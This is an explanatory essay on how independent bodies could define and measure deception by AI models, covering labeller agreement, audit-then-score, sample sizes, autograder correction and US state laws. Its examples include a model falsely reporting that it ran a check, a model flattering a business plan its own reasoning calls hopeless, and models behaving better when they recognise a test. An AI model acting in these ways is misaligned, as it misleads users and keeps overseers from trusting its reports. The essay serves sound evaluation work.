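In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of authority over a test. Framework authority is the power to decide what counts as harm, which metrics and automated graders to use, and how to analyse the results. Content authority is only the power to add tasks, data or languages to someone else's framework. In a 2025 exercise run by government AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. A developer that invites outsiders to contribute test questions likewise gives them content authority but keeps framework authority.

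An independent body with authority over the framework would have to write a definition of deception, such as "a response is deceptive if it would lead an ordinary user to a false belief that could affect a decision, and the model's inputs, tool records or written reasoning contained the correct information." The second condition separates deception from ordinary error. Graders would not have to prove what the model intended, but they would find omissions hard to classify.

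| What the model does | Counting false statements only | Counting misleading omissions too |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that it ran a check when its log shows no check | deceptive | deceptive |
| Praises a business plan that its written reasoning calls hopeless | deceptive | deceptive |
| Recommends a product without mentioning a fault listed in its instructions | not deceptive | deceptive |
| Gives a wrong date, with no correct date available to it | not deceptive | not deceptive |
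| Plays a lying character at the user's request | not deceptive | not deceptive |

If 60 of 10,000 conversations contain a false statement of this kind and another 140 contain only a misleading omission, the deception rate is 0.6% if only the false statements count and 2% if the omissions count too. Developers could fairly object that neither definition is neutral. A shop may have good reasons not to let its chatbot list every fault in a product, and a consumer group may still call the result deceptive. If an outside body chose the definition, this conflict would remain, but the party with a stake in the score could no longer settle it in private. The outside body could also publish both rates.

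The definition has to be final before anyone sees results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the evaluator record a plan before testing, covering the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. The evaluator can change the plan later but has to document and justify each change, and the report has to separate planned tests from exploratory ones. An evaluator who got a result of 2% and then dropped omissions from the definition would have to disclose that change publicly.

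Two 2026 papers differ on who should decide what an evaluation tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments that verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This holds the developer to a specific statement, but one the developer chose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". An evaluator could do both by testing the developer's claim as worded, then applying an independent definition to the same conversations.

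The test has to match the claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. For example, a low rate of deception in short English question-and-answer sessions is weak evidence that a model will report honestly on its own work after six hours of writing software.

### Measuring agreement between labellers

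Two people would label each conversation separately, without knowing which company's model produced it. If they often disagree, the definition is too vague or the cases are too hard, and the measured deception rate will depend on who did the labeling.

The share of cases on which they agree is a poor guide when deception is rare. Suppose two people label 100 conversations. They both call six deceptive and 88 honest, and they split on the other six. They agree 94% of the time, but they would also agree often if they labelled at random in the same proportions. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

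α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is 6%. The two people produced 200 labels, 18 "deceptive" and 182 "honest". Two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ about 16.5% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.165, or about 0.64. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half the conversations had been deceptive, the same 94% agreement would have given an alpha of 0.88.

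In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) used alpha to check labels for the political neutrality of AI answers about the news, a subject at least as contested as deception. All five researchers are affiliated with Forum AI, a company that builds expert-based evaluations. Senior practitioners from fields such as intelligence, law and journalism explained in interviews how they would judge particular AI answers. A small internal group turned the interviews into written standards. Two experts who had not helped write the standards then applied them independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Forum AI aimed for an alpha of at least 0.67, following Krippendorff's guidance, and then tuned an automated judge to reproduce the settled labels.

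| What the experts labelled | Alpha between two experts (95% range) | Automated judge's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 (0.52–0.83) | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 (0.60–0.83) | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) | 0.79 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Three of the four alphas reach 0.67, but the whole range lies above 0.67 only for the type of source. With 100 to 160 test items per label and two experts, the study is too small to rule out weak agreement on the others. Still, it is encouraging that people who had no part in writing a standard of neutrality could apply it with some consistency.

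Forum AI also compared its judge with two AI coding agents that wrote their own scoring guides without expert help. At spotting bad sources, its judge scored 0.79 on a chance-corrected measure of agreement with the experts, while the agents scored 0.03 and 0.30. Some gap was inevitable because Forum AI had tuned its judge to the experts' categories and the agents never saw an expert label. The company's test material includes customer-specific tasks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that expert guidance is worth paying for. The judge's scores for the sourcing of whole answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

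High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that AI evaluators and developers' staff belong to the same circles and hold similar views about risk, which could produce an ideological "monoculture". Forum AI recruits across political lines for this reason, but Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have produced different labels. An evaluator of deception could test this by having a second panel, say of consumer lawyers and ordinary users, relabel part of the sample. The evaluator could then publish how the two sets of labels differ.

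*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat disagreement between labellers as noise, when it is information. In the example of 100 conversations, the six split decisions are worth reporting because the deception rate is 6% if all six were honest and 12% if all were deceptive. A reader who sees only the final labels after a tie-break can't see that range. Keeping both original labels on file would preserve it and takes almost no extra work. Goldfarb and colleagues gave every case a single label but plan to keep ambiguous cases marked as ambiguous in future.

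### Letting the developer contest a label

Developers know their systems far better than outsiders do, and some labels will be wrong because the labeller lacked that knowledge. A transcript might seem to show a model inventing a test result when the test had run under another name. The developer should be able to point out such errors without deciding the label.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) offer a procedure for this called audit-then-score, which they developed to check claims in AI-written research reports. They first asked PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%, provided that any rejection of a claim with an error counted as correct.

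Under audit-then-score, the labels stay open to challenge:

1. A model checks each claim. If it disagrees with the label on file, it has to submit evidence.
2. An auditor compares that evidence with the reasons on file and keeps or changes the label.
3. The model receives its score only after these changes. The old labels remain available as an earlier version of the benchmark.

Experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9% after they had worked as auditors for four rounds. The models that raised the challenges also became more capable from round to round, so better help may explain part of the experts' improvement. The result still suggests that people are better at judging between two reasoned positions than at finding every error alone. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* states the broader lesson in its title.

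Amazon has an interest in the method. Four of the six researchers are affiliated with its AGI group, and a fifth did part of the work as an intern there. Amazon develops its own AI models, and the procedure lets a model under test argue for changes to its own answer key. Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the human auditor with an AI agent and found that it could settle disputes successfully. If the agent came from the company whose model was being tested, that company would again be grading its own model.

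The procedure examines a label only when a challenger disagrees with it, so it misses errors that the model and the labeller share. If a developer were the challenger, the procedure would also be as one-sided as OpenAI's review of SWE-bench. An evaluator could reduce both problems by also sending auditors a random sample of uncontested labels and by letting outside researchers file challenges.

### Test cases and raw transcripts

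The evaluator would write the test conversations and keep them private. Forum AI publishes its standards and validation method but not its test questions, because vendors could tune their models to them. It aims to reuse about 65% of the questions from one round to the next so that scores stay comparable, and replaces the rest.

NIST can keep its photographs from vendors because the vendors send NIST their software. The developer of a frontier model is unlikely to hand over a copy of the model, and if the evaluator sends questions to the developer's servers, the developer can record them. Kalkar and colleagues recommend controlled-access environments that limit what anyone can copy or retain. Their aim is to protect the developer's secrets, but these environments could also protect the evaluator's questions.

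Developers also object that some test material is too dangerous to share. This is a serious concern for biological weapons, where both the questions and the answers could help an attacker. It hardly applies to deception, since a conversation in which a chatbot lies about a refund is harmless to read. Even for weapons, the danger only limits how many people may hold the test material. A small, security-checked team could hold it while a broader panel decided in general terms what level of help counts as a failure.

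The model may also behave better when it recognises a written test, as Apollo Research (2026) warns, so the evaluator needs a sample of real conversations too, with users' identities removed. The sample needs to include the model's written reasoning and the records of any tools it used, because these show whether the correct information was available. Without them, nobody could label a response deceptive under the definition above.

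As in Transluce's pilot, the result also depends on who draws the sample. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor has to trust the company. They put the best current practice at the first level. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, an evaluator who reads transcripts at a developer's office can check the labels thoroughly but has to trust, to some extent, that the developer has supplied all the transcripts.

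### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a developer claims that fewer than one in 10,000 conversations involve deception. The evaluator reads n conversations, chosen at random, and finds none. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that fits the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

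Reading 1,000 conversations without finding any deception shows only that the rate of deception is probably below 0.3%. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000, the evaluator has to read about 30,000 conversations and find none that are deceptive. If one is deceptive, the number needed rises to about 47,000. If the readers notice only 80% of deceptive conversations, they have to read about 37,500 without finding any.

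The conversations also have to be independent of each other. If the evaluator runs 100 scenarios 300 times each, it has 30,000 transcripts but may have learned about little more than 100 situations.

Reading 30,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or about six weeks for ten people working full-time. Developers release models too often to wait that long each time. But the evaluator can write the definition, train the labellers and build the test set long before a release, and can keep reading transcripts afterwards. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Brundage and colleagues add that findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for instance because the developer has changed the model. A developer could still release the model before the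 reading was finished, but it could not advertise a rate of one in 10,000 until people had read the transcripts.

### Correcting an autograder's count

An autograder could read all 30,000 conversations in a short time, but its mistakes would distort the rate. Suppose an autograder flags 2% of outputs as deceptive. People have checked it against their own labels and found that it catches 80% of deceptive outputs (its recall, or sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of honest ones (its specificity). If the true rate is p, the share it flags is 0.80p + 0.01(1 − p). Rearranging gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

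true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01/0.79, or about 1.3%. In 100,000 outputs, the numbers look like this:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,013 | 987 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 253 | 97,747 | 98,000 |
| Total | 1,266 | 98,734 | 100,000 |

Nearly half of the flags are wrong. The autograder also misses 253 deceptive outputs, but its false alarms outnumber its misses, so the raw 2% is too high.

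The correction depends heavily on specificity. If the true specificity were 99.5%, the same 2% would imply a deception rate of 1.9%. At 98.5% it would imply 0.6%, and at 98% it would imply no deception at all. To measure a specificity of about 99% to within 0.2 points, people would have to label roughly 9,500 honest outputs. An autograder reduces the human labelling needed for each new model, provided its error rates carry over to that model, but someone independent still has to label many outputs first. A developer that supplied its own specificity figure could move the final rate almost anywhere between zero and 2% without changing any transcripts.

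### Paying, settling disputes and publishing

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a compulsory fund whose administrator picks and pays the evaluator, much as Gujarat's regulator came to assign pollution auditors. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Evaluators would not be allowed to sell the companies advice on fixing the faults they found. As a warning, Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for ratings of their own securities, and a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

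The proposal goes further than the current pilots, in which assessors mostly take no fee but rely on developers for access. It comes from researchers at evaluation organisations, which would stand to receive money from such a fund, though the case for separating payment from the choice of assessor doesn't depend on who makes it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, is a weaker version of this arrangement. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million, so it can't easily withdraw money over a ruling it dislikes, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

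Disputes about access and disputes about labels should be decided by different bodies. Under the same proposal, an arbitration authority would make the final decision on whether a company must hand over a particular set of logs. If the company contested a finding, a panel of evaluators who had not worked on the original evaluation would review it, and the record would show any point they could not settle. The company and the body that licenses evaluators would see the full report, while the public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, what it concluded and what it could not examine.

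Publishing an evaluation doesn't guarantee that the company will respond. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from November 2026, reviewed 449 outside evaluation reports and identified 179 findings of significant risk. It found no public record of a specific and proportionate company response to 154 of them (86%). Some companies may have fixed a fault without crediting the evaluator, so the true share of neglected findings is probably lower. But nobody outside the company could tell an unannounced fix from no fix, and an evaluator who found a 2% deception rate would want to retest the model after the developer reported a repair.

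### Allowing "not enough evidence"

Suppose a developer claims that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations involve deception. An evaluator who must choose between pass and fail may have to guess. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence to be a valid result.

| Conversations read | Deceptive | True rate, at 95% confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | at most 0.3% | not enough evidence |
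| 5,000 | 0 | at most 0.06% | supported |
| 5,000 | 15 | at least 0.18% | contradicted |

The verdict on the top row is that the test was too small to support a conclusion, even though the result looks like a perfect score and a developer would be tempted to present it as one.

The verdict is also "not enough evidence" if the developer withholds the tool records, because the labellers then can't tell a lie from a mistake. For this to work, that verdict has to leave the developer worse off than a pass would. Otherwise, a developer that expects a bad result gains by supplying as little as possible. Customers and regulators can give the developer a reason to open its records by treating its claim as not yet proved.

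### Who sets the criteria in law

US states have begun to legislate for outside checks on AI developers, but their laws differ on who decides what the checker looks for. Several refer to independent verification organisations, which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems.

| Law or bill | Who sets the criteria | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | the developer, in its own safety framework | no audit required |
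| Illinois SB 315 | the developer, in its own safety framework | compulsory yearly audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | the verification organisation proposes its own methods; the state decides which organisations qualify | voluntary |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | the state | voluntary pilot with up to five organisations |
| FRONTIER AI Act (introduced in Congress) | a federal agency would develop evaluation standards | compulsory, every six months |

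*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the governor, advised the state to "trust but verify" and recommended third-party evaluation. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not require an audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the California, New York and Illinois laws are nearly identical except that Illinois requires an audit, and that OpenAI has endorsed the approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also has its signatories write their own safety frameworks.

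Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own framework and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

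The audit could catch a developer that promised to test for something and didn't, but it would do little about a promise that was too narrow. An earlier version of the bill, on the Illinois General Assembly's website, defines the framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so an auditor would have no reason to examine everyday deception of users. The developer also hires the auditor, as large platforms do under the Digital Services Act.

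California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, gives the checker more freedom. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, applicants to become verification organisations must propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The state's Government Operations Agency decides by 2028 what qualifies an applicant. An outside body could therefore write its own definition of deception and win official recognition for it. But developers don't have to hire a verification organisation, and those that do can pay market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. A developer could hire the organisation whose definition suited it best, as banks once did with rating agencies.

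Earlier versions of the bill would have settled more of this. CalMatters' *SB 813*, which collects official summaries of each version, shows that one version would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI systems. The original version instead offered companies an incentive. In a lawsuit over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The final law drops both provisions and treats an audit only as relevant evidence.

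In Connecticut's pilot, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the state sets the standards for risk, rather than the developer or the organisation it hires. Participation is voluntary, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil cases. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. That could happen in Connecticut if the standards are weak, because a company could then defend itself in court with a certificate that was easy to get.

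The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo assessments by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would develop frameworks and standards for evaluation. This comes closest to the arrangement in Gujarat, where the government sets the limit and someone else takes the reading. But the bill covers only catastrophic risks, as does a separate federal discussion draft from June.

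Developers are also trying to influence these definitions before they become law. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has floated a draft bill in Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model would kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A high threshold may be sensible for deciding when the government can intervene in a company's products. If Congress also used it to decide what evaluators look for, they would have nothing to report about a model that misled one user in fifty.
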